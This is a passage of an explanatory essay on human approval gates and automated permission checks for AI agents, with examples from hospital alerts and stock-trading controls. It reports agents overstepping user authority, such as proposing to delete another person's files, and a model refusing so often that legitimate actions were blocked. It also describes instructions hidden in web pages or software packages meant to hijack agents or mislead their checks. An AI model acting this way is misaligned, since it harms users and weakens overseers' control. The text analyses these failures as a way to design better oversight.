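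Random requests tend to bunch together, and a busy reviewer has few quiet moments to catch up, so increasing requests by about a third, from 20 to 27 an hour, makes the wait more than four times as long. Agents that send requests in bursts would make the wait even longer. Above 30 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing.

The wait counts as response time when judging whether a gate is worthwhile. An 18-minute wait alone would exceed the 15 minutes the online shop can survive without payments. Moving rare urgent requests to the front of the queue would cut their wait to a little under two minutes, the average time left on the review in progress. This only works if software can recognise an urgent request without relying on the agent to label it urgent.

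A reviewer can also shorten the queue by reading less. If each review took one minute instead of two, the average wait at 27 requests an hour would fall from 18 minutes to about 49 seconds. A manager who tracked only waiting times would see a large improvement, even if the reviewer had stopped checking the requests.

### Cutting the list of requests

The first step is to remove approval requests that need no decision. Commands that only read information can usually run without approval, unless the information is sensitive. Changes that are easy to undo usually don't need approval either. For example, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the current project without any check, because developers can review and reverse those edits through version control.

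Standing permissions can remove other approval requests, but they need to be narrow. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises limiting each permission to a specific command, form of parameters or resource, and warns against permissions that cover every future operation of a type. Yet 43% of Claude Code users had such broad rules, which let programs such as Python run freely, and a Python script can do nearly anything a shell command can.

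To shorten the list of actions that wait for approval, somebody has to settle the routine cases beforehand, and users asked to write the rules may not settle many of them. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most of the decisions, and the group blocked less overreach than the people who approved every action.

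**An automated check can then decide routine actions that still carry some risk.** In Anthropic's auto mode, a model first makes a quick decision, erring on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons about it more carefully before deciding. Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the two together blocked only 0.4%.

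When an agent's action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to escalate to a person. People therefore find out when an agent is blocked repeatedly, without having to approve everything it does.

Ordinary code can do the check, and it is better than a language model at comparing an identifier with a list. AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the final risk rating of an action. A malicious web page that misleads an agent could also mislead a model that reads the same page into rating the agent's next action as safe.

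When similar requests can wait, reviewing them together once a day spares the reviewer from switching between tasks and makes odd ones easier to spot. A storage volume that someone used yesterday looks suspicious next to seven that nobody has used for a year. The list should not have an "approve all" button, at least for actions that nobody can undo, because the reviewer may then approve everything without checking each request.

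**Human approval suits irreversible actions that allow enough time for it.** Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on, and says auto mode does not replace careful human review there. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, an engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode for such work and verifies each step by hand. Engineers at two other companies want to personally approve messages to other people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous.

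This advice seems to clash with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It is sound only if the few remaining reviews are very different from the study's, and reviewers have enough time, the relevant facts on the screen and something at stake. Sending people fewer, suspicious requests is not enough. In Yan's second group, seven of the ten prompts were for actions that went too far, and participants still approved 46% of those.

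### What automated checks miss

Automated checks can also fail when instructions are vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code using deliberately ambiguous requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. In one test, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without specifying whose, and the agent proposed deleting another person's.

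The checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. For Claude Code, they approved 13 of 24. These were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, unlike the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that neither the request nor the earlier results had mentioned. A human reviewer who did not know the rule would have had the same problem, though the person who made the request might have noticed.

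When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the rule, such as one limiting deletions to a particular owner, environment and component, the share of those 132 actions that the checks missed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the rules included, no agent proposed an action outside its authority. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key, and an organisation's own rules will have gaps.

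A more capable model did not reliably reduce mistakes. It made no fewer in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block. This also raised the number of legitimate actions blocked in another set of tasks from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Some commands cannot be judged from their text. A command to cancel a job by number doesn't show who owns the job, just as the command in the PocketOS incident didn't show what the volume held. Even with the rules stated, checks given only the request and the commands missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations. Adding the results of earlier commands reduced this to 4%. But those results may contain text planted by an attacker, which is why Anthropic hides them from its check. A good compromise might be for trusted software to look up the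 job's owner and give the check only that fact.

The check can also be wrong about what the user has agreed to. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

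Attackers are a separate concern. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode through instructions hidden in web pages and other content, and none succeeded. The developer Simon Willison wrote about auto mode in August 2026, agreeing that constant approval prompts do not work but asking for more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running tests, and doubts that any check like auto mode's could stop it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

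These weaknesses are a reason to choose carefully what the check decides, but people should not review everything instead, since they missed most of the obvious dangers in Anthropic's study. The person who assigns a task should state what the agent may access or change, and fixed rules should enforce as many of those limits as possible. If a mistake would be irreversible and there is time for review, a person should decide even if the action passes the check. Planting a dangerous command from time to time is also a useful way to test both the check and the reviewers.

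### Sorting the shop's requests

Suppose the online shop starts with a gate on everything, and its agent sends one engineer 27 requests an hour. These figures are invented:

| Request | Number per hour | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Read a server's status | 15 | Runs without approval |
| Archive logs | 9 | Runs if the files are in a listed log folder |
| Restart a web server | 2 | Runs if software confirms that the server is failing and no other restart is under way |
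| Delete an old storage volume | 1 | Goes on a daily list for an engineer |

When every action waits for approval, the engineer handles 216 requests in an eight-hour shift, which takes seven hours and 12 minutes at two minutes each. Deletions are the most dangerous requests, but they get the same two minutes as the rest. Looking up what a volume holds takes three minutes, so deletions still get no effective review.

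Under the new arrangement, only the eight deletions need the engineer's approval. The engineer can spend 20 minutes on each and finish in two hours and 40 minutes. The shop also writes down what "old" means, for example that a volume belongs to the test environment and no server has used it for 90 days. Software keeps any volume that does not fit this definition off the agent's list. For each volume on the list, the screen shows when anyone last used it and whether it holds customer records. The engineer approves volumes by their exact identifiers, and the agent can delete only those.

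The other three rows also carry some risk. A log folder might contain something that isn't a log, and broken monitoring might make a healthy server look as if it is failing. But either mistake would be minor, so an engineer doesn't need to review every one of these requests.

Switching the payment database is too urgent to wait for the daily list. The engineer now has over five hours of the shift free, so is more likely to be available if the database fails during the day. At night, the request would still have to reach someone who is asleep.

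## Calling a person in, and what happens if nobody answers

If the payment database fails at 3 a.m., the agent's request has to wake somebody, and the shop has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. An escalation rule covers both in five parts: the trigger, the recipient, the deadline, the information the recipient gets, and the default on silence, which is what the system does when no reviewer answers in time.

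In *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues set out such a rule for SCREEN, a trial of an automatic sepsis alert on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. When a patient had two out of three warning signs, one of which is low blood pressure, the alert appeared in the patient's record and on a device carried by the ward's charge nurse. It prompted the nurse to notify a physician and the physician to assess the patient. Nurses had a target of 15 minutes to acknowledge the alert, which the researchers called overstretched, and physicians had 30. If nobody answered, ordinary care continued, because it did not depend on a response to the alert.

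### Eleven minutes in stroke care

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it with a device threaded up from the groin. Every delay makes the treatment less effective, and several teams have to prepare for it. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that searches brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts the whole team by phone, on average within five minutes of the scan. The app also displays the images and lets the team exchange messages.

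Four hospitals in the Houston area switched the alerts on at different times, so that the researchers could separate the software's effect from any general improvement in stroke care. Among 243 treated patients, the alerts cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median before the alerts was 100 minutes.

It is much less clear whether patients were better off. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the alerts on were living independently, compared with 32% of the others, but chance could easily produce that difference. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than 11 minutes could plausibly achieve, and the researchers had no clear explanation for it. The trial also included only patients who had the procedure, so it could not measure how often alerts called the team in unnecessarily.

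Before-and-after studies also found that care became faster, but they are weaker evidence because a hospital may be getting faster anyway. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes one study of 262 patients in which the time to the procedure fell by 15 minutes and transfers from outlying hospitals became 37 minutes faster. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, also found an improvement at a single centre, though one of them works for the software's maker.

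Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that the alert saved time partly because it arrived before anyone had read the scan and partly because the teams could prepare at the same time instead of one after another. Staff may also have hurried because everyone in the group could see how long they took.

### Sepsis alerts that staff answer, and ones they don't

Doctors who treat sepsis must also act quickly, but its early signs are vaguer than those of a blocked artery. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool that hundreds of US hospitals had installed. The NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%, though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the alerts were right, according to Patient Safety Solutions. *When the algorithm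 passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged just 13% of the tool's alerts in 2023.

Clinicians responded far more often to TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At the clinicians' request, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. But clinicians evaluated only 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. That may be quick enough for many patients on a ward, but it would be too slow for a shop that needs an answer within 15 minutes.

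The best-known TREWS result, from 2022, concerns 6,877 patients whose sepsis the alert had identified before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had 18.7% lower mortality than the rest. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and nobody assigned them at random to a quick or a slow confirmation, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this as a trial that showed reduced mortality. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* offers an alternative explanation, that a late confirmation may reflect a small or overwhelmed team. Such a team would also treat its patients less well for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for as many differences as they could, but they were limited to what the hospitals had recorded.

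Randomised evidence has since come from the SCREEN trial, published in 2025 and covering 60,055 patients. According to a summary in Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died with the alert and 3.1% without it. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert. The adjustment is reasonable, since the trial ran through the pandemic and the alert group had more than twice the share of COVID-19 patients. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. Patients in the alert group also had more emergency resuscitation calls, more new dialysis and more *C. difficile* infections, so the extra attention may have done some harm. Nurses acknowledged the alert for only 73% of the patients who had one, despite the targets and the dashboards on which managers could watch response times.

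*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two smaller randomised studies. In one, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell by only four minutes. Messaging a pharmacist is an attractive model for an escalation rule because the second recipient has their own task to start. But the study tested the flag and the message together, so the message may not have caused the improvement.

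Epic has also replaced its model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the new version was better than the old one at all four health systems they studied. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's could get far too many alerts or far too few. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

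### Alongside the work or in its way

All these alerts ran alongside normal care. If the stroke team had ignored their phones, a radiologist would still have read the scan, and the patient would have lost only the time the alert would have saved. An approval gate stops the work until someone answers, so a slow response causes delay from the first minute. The stroke trial is therefore good evidence for calling people early, but it doesn't show that an approval gate can be quick.

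The shop can shorten the wait at its approval gate by calling the engineer early. Suppose the agent takes five minutes to diagnose a database failure and only then asks for approval. If the engineer takes six minutes to respond and four to review the request, and the switch takes one more, payments resume after 16 minutes, which is past the shop's limit. If ordinary software calls the engineer as soon as payments stop, the engineer can be heading to the laptop during the diagnosis, and the total falls to 11 minutes.

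Early calls bring more false alarms, which is presumably why the clinicians wanted TREWS to wait. A shop whose payments fail once a month can reasonably wake an engineer for a few faults that fix themselves. But if its monitoring raises a false alarm every night, the engineer will soon start ignoring the calls.

### Four defaults on silence

When nobody answers, the system can refuse the action, go ahead with it, move to a safe holding state, or pass the request to another reviewer. The best choice depends on how directly the agent's output leads to action, how fast the loss grows, and, for actions, the stakes.

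| The agent's output | Loss grows by the minute | Loss grows over days or weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Informs a person | Pass the alert on until someone acknowledges it | Leave it on a daily list |
| Recommends an action | Pass it on, and hold if possible | Let it expire, then raise it again with fresh data |
| Acts, with minor harm if wrong | Act within preset limits | Refuse and ask again |
| Acts, with severe harm if wrong | Hold, and pass the request on meanwhile | Refuse and ask again |

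Restarting one web server belongs in the third row, so the agent may go ahead if nobody objects. Deleting old storage volumes belongs at the bottom right. If the engineer doesn't review Friday's list, the agent leaves the volumes in place until Monday.

Rejecting a request because nobody answered is dangerous when doing nothing is the riskier choice. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents in factories and elsewhere, describes an agent that asks to make an emergency stop of a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the platform rejects the request and the line keeps running. That is sensible if the worst outcome is a batch of bad parts, but not if the fault could injure someone.

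An agent that goes ahead when nobody answers has the most freedom when its reviewers are overloaded, which is often when something unusual is going on. An attacker who can flood the reviewers with requests can also get an action through without anyone approving it.

A holding state limits the damage while people are on their way, much as a stock exchange can pause trading. But people have to build and rehearse it beforehand, and it usually becomes less safe the longer it lasts. For example, a shop that stops taking payments to protect its data is safe for perhaps a few minutes.

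Passing the request to someone else only postpones the problem, because the last person may not answer either. Suppose three engineers each have a 70% chance of answering in time. If their chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But a phone network fault or a company party could make all three unreachable at once. Each new person also has to learn about the situation from scratch, and may assume that a colleague is already handling it. The chain therefore has to end in one of the other three defaults.

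### What agent platforms do after a timeout

HiveMQ lets customers choose between continuing, skipping the action for now, and rejecting it. If they choose nothing, the platform waits five minutes and then continues as if a person had approved. New agents don't require approval until somebody configures them to.

The platform has a stricter "controlled" setting, under which an action should run only after explicit approval. However, according to the documentation, the fallback is "continue" unless someone changes it, and customers should set it to "reject" for controlled actions. A customer would be wise to do so and then leave a test request unanswered to see what happens.

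For nights, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or continuing after a short timeout if the action is acceptable without approval. Staffed hours would suit the shop's deletions well. The three timeout actions do not include a holding state or a second reviewer, so a customer who wants either has to build it.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises customers to configure timeouts that pass a request to a secondary reviewer or fall back to a safe default. It lists approval workflows without a timeout as a common mistake, because the agent may stall indefinitely while the reviewer is away. AWS leaves customers the hard part of deciding what a safe default is.

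### What the person needs to know

An engineer woken by a call does not know what happened in the last ten minutes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades agents partly by who or what takes over when they cannot continue. Hsu and colleagues write that when a person takes over on request, "the handoff is where the risk resides". They argue that because supervisors tend to disengage, an agent that runs unattended but has a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person. They base this on older research on automation, including driving, and do not measure how long a handover takes.

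GitHub's engineers needed ten minutes to understand their 2018 outage, which is a rough guide to how long this step takes. The shop's plan allows three. If its engineer also needed ten, the response, the review and the switch would take 18 minutes, and the shop would miss its limit even with an early call. The shop can only find out how long its own engineers need by calling them without warning during a rehearsal and timing them until they describe the situation correctly.

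AWS recommends that a review request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of what the agent has done. Someone called in cold also needs to know how long they have and what will happen if they do nothing. For the payment database, the first screen should answer these questions:

- What can customers not do, and since when?
- What has the agent already changed?
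- How many orders is the standby missing?
- After the switch, what can nobody undo?
- What will the software do without an answer, and at what time?
- Who else has the software called?

Software should fill in these facts from its own measurements. The agent's explanation can go further down, since reviewers who see a recommendation first tend to follow it. The agent should stop making changes while the engineer reads, or the screen will be out of date before the engineer finishes.

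The wording of a request can also mislead the reviewer. In one HiveMQ example, the agent waits for a reply before it changes an alarm threshold, but its message begins "I adjusted the threshold", so a tired reviewer could reasonably conclude that it was too late to object.

### When the escalations become a flood

An escalation rule that works for one request a night can fail at thirty. AWS advises monitoring the length of the approval queue, which gives some warning. HiveMQ points out that if an agent runs every two minutes and each request stays open for five minutes, requests from several runs pile up.

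The first step is to find out whether the requests share a cause. A broken network link might make forty servers look faulty, but an engineer needs only one message, about the link. Hospitals can similarly silence repeat alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, though the remaining ones were no more likely to be right. A long silence can hide a new problem, so the shop should let a request through if the situation has changed.

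If most of the requests are of one kind, the shop should take that action away from the agent until someone has written a better rule. HiveMQ also suggests having the agent ask for approval only when its confidence is low, for example below 0.85. This reduces the number of requests, but it doesn't catch errors the agent makes with high confidence.

A second reviewer helps when the requests are varied and each one needs a person. In the earlier queue of 27 requests an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average wait from 18 minutes to about 30 seconds. But if both reviewers have to approve every request, the total work doubles and the queue is no shorter.

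Stopping the agent is right when nobody can explain the flood of requests, or when they look like an attack or a malfunction. The shop could set a limit in advance, say ten unexplained escalations in ten minutes, at which software suspends the agent's permission to make changes but still lets it read and report. Fixed procedures such as the database switch should not depend on the agent, so that suspending it does not stop customers from paying.

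### The rule for the payment database

The shop first needs a holding state. When the main database fails, the checkout could keep taking orders, store them in a separate queue and charge customers later. Neither copy of the database would take new orders in the meantime, so the two would not end up with different records, as GitHub's did. Some cards would later be declined and some goods would be out of stock, but most sales would still go through. Suppose this reduces the cost of waiting from $2,000 a minute to $500.

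The holding state also makes it worthwhile for the shop to wait for a person, but only if someone answers more than half the time. Without it, ten minutes of waiting cost $20,000 and the review avoided an expected $10,000, so the gate lost money. In the holding state, the same wait costs $5,000, so the gate saves an expected $5,000 when somebody answers and loses $5,000 when nobody does.

These are the steps, counted in minutes from the moment payments stop:

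| Minute | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Starts the holding state and calls the first engineer, while the agent diagnoses the fault without changing anything |
| 3 | Calls a second engineer if nobody has started a review |
| 6 | Calls the head of operations if nobody has started a review |
| 10 | Runs the rehearsed switch if nobody has started a review |
| 14 | Runs the rehearsed switch if someone has started but not decided |

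The software calls an engineer and starts a timer when the main database stops responding and the payment provider's own count of completed payments drops to zero. If the count is normal, it calls an engineer but starts no timer.

The automatic switch also requires that the main database be unable to accept new orders and that the standby be no more than 30 seconds behind. If either condition isn't met, the shop stays in the holding state and the software keeps calling people. After an hour, the software closes the checkout, because by then the shop may be selling goods it doesn't have.

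The last row of the table is there because an engineer might answer the call and fall asleep again before making a decision, which should not block the switch all night. An engineer who needs longer can press "hold", which stops the timer and records who chose to wait.

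## Setting limits in advance for decisions too fast to review

The shop's rule for its payment database gives people ten minutes to respond, but many automated actions leave no time at all. This was true of stock trading well before AI agents existed, because a broker's software can send thousands of orders while a person reads one. Brokers and exchanges therefore rely heavily on preset limits. Some of these limits have failed at great expense, and regulators have documented the failures almost minute by minute.

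### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it set out to install new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes what happened next.

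The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The function broke a customer's order into many small ones, and it originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested the function. On 1 August 2012 the flag switched Power Peg on again, with nothing to stop it when an order was complete.

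| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these messages before the market opens |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without end |
| Around the opening | Senior staff notice large positions building up in one account |
| Over the next 45 minutes | While looking for the cause, staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, so those servers activate Power Peg too |
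| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

The faulty servers turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half of warning, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, people saw that something was wrong, but their monitoring screen listed positions without their limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

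Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Even someone who could see the positions perfectly as they grew would have reacted too late, but software that blocked further orders at the limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

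The SEC also describes comparing the orders that leave the router with those that entered it, a check that needs no judgement about size. If customers have asked for 10,000 shares and the router has already bought 10,000, the next purchase must be a mistake.

One of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. But the firm had no such control on the router and no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

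### Five seconds in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, an automatic pause seems to have worked in one market while pricing in others broke down. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint account by the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion.

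The company's software aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This limited the rate of selling, but the limit rose with trading volume. The software sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official describing the investigation, says that without a limit on price or time, the order went through much faster than might have been expected.

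By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen below 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The market reopened with an auction, prices stabilised, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

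Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. The pause probably helped because it let new buy orders arrive before the next sale, although we can't rule out from one event that prices would have recovered anyway. Either way, a pause can be useful even if nobody makes a decision during it.

No trading pause for individual shares covered every exchange. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rule, but orders went elsewhere and prices kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54 p.m. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records that some were at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. Most prices were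 back to normal by 3:08 p.m.

Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Few agent operators can reverse their agents' actions this way. For example, they can't undo an email that a customer has already received.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Unlike Knight, whose router had too few limits, Citigroup had plenty on 2 May 2022, when a trader at its London-based subsidiary meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. One unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

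Before continuing, the trader checked one figure, which should have been the value of the basket. But a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field read −58,000,000, which looked right.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the subsidiary's other UK regulator, reports that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once without scrolling. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

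| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended them after trading had begun | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| They sold | $1.4 billion |

Software stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The $1.4 billion that sold was still 24 times what the trader had intended, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares.

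The software spread the orders over the day, so it sold only about $100 million a minute. The loss could have been much larger if it had tried to sell everything at once. The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled at 9:10:30. The slow rate gave a person time to intervene, even though nobody had meaningfully approved the trade.

Citigroup's most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. The hard limit for each order was $2 billion, but the average order was $1.27 billion, so most orders passed. The bank's New York desk had had a limit on the total since 2013, but the London desk had only a soft one, at $100 million. This limit triggered, but it displayed a message that the basket's value was unavailable because market data was missing. If software can't calculate the figure that a limit depends on, it should block the action.

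Another limit had been too loose for two years. Citigroup's software suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within four days. It also cut the limit for each order to $250 million and added a $4 billion hard block for baskets.

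People were also supposed to be watching. The software generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that normally handled them was on leave. The team covering for it called colleagues and read the news to find out why the market was falling, but didn't connect the fall to Citigroup's own orders. A third team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an email at 9:31. The two regulators fined the subsidiary £61.6 million in total.

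### How an order passes through the controls

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares at up to $50 each when the last trade was at $40. Brokers and exchanges check orders like this against limits set in advance.

The broker's software first checks the customer's **credit** limit. It adds the $500,000 order to the customer's existing positions and unfilled orders, and rejects the order if the total would exceed the limit. The total has to include unfilled orders, which Knight's position limits left out, because otherwise a fast program could send hundreds of orders before the first one was counted.

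The software next checks the order's **size and price**. It might reject any order above 20,000 shares, or above 30% of the shares traded on a normal day. It also compares the $50 price with the market. A 10% limit would block an offer 25% above the last trade, which is probably a typing error.

A **rate limit** restricts how often the program can act. It can cap the number of messages per second, or the number of times a strategy may repeat before software switches it off. Each of Knight's small orders might have passed a size check, but together they led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second.

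Once the order reaches an exchange, it is subject to limits that apply to everyone. A **price band** allows trades only within a range around a recent average. If the average is $40 and the band is 5%, the shares can trade between $38 and $42. The first US rule after the flash crash was cruder. It stopped trading in a share for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. Berman reports broad support in the industry for bands, because prices can recover inside them without a halt. US exchanges later adopted bands, with a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

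A **market-wide halt** stops trading in all stocks. In the US, during most of the trading day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day.

The last control is the **kill switch**, which cancels a firm's unfilled orders and prevents new ones. It cannot undo completed trades. After its orders stopped, Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares and had to take the loss on them.

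### What the rules require

The SEC had adopted a rule on these controls in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's accident. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with direct access to the market to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The broker must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that appear to duplicate others. It has to keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them.

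The rule requires credit and size checks to work before an order enters the market and surveillance staff to receive "immediate" reports of completed trades, but it sets no response time in seconds. It doesn't set the thresholds either, which SEC staff left to the "exercise of reasonable business judgment" in 2014, according to Mondaq. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC (2013) case, the first under the rule.

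The EU's detailed regulation on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, requires limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, software must disable a strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it, and a firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately in an emergency.

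A fast alert is useful mainly if software has already slowed or stopped the damage. Knight would have lost about $850,000 in five seconds. Citigroup's alerts came almost that quickly, but they didn't help its trader, who cancelled the orders 14 minutes later.

On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) updated its guidance with the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which draws on a review of how firms use pre-trade controls. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing is not binding, but it treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that firms should be able to show that their limits are well calibrated, and should apply them cumulatively so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting a large order into small ones. Citigroup's basket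 accidentally got past a $2 billion per-order limit in much the same way.

### What limits can make worse

Preset limits can also deepen a crisis. Berman and colleagues at the SEC interviewed trading firms about the flash crash and found that many had stopped buying because they had reached their own limits on positions, risk or losses. Some also doubted that the prices they saw were real. Each limit was sensible for the firm that set it, but together the limits removed buyers when they were most needed. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. About $25 million of purchases might have halted the fall.

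Berman compares the firms to spectators in a stadium, who can all see if everyone stands or everyone sits, but not if half stand and half sit. This is an argument for firms pausing together, but it does not show that they would have done better without limits, since some would have kept buying on faulty data.

A halt may also encourage the selling it is meant to calm. Traders who expect the market to close may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule.

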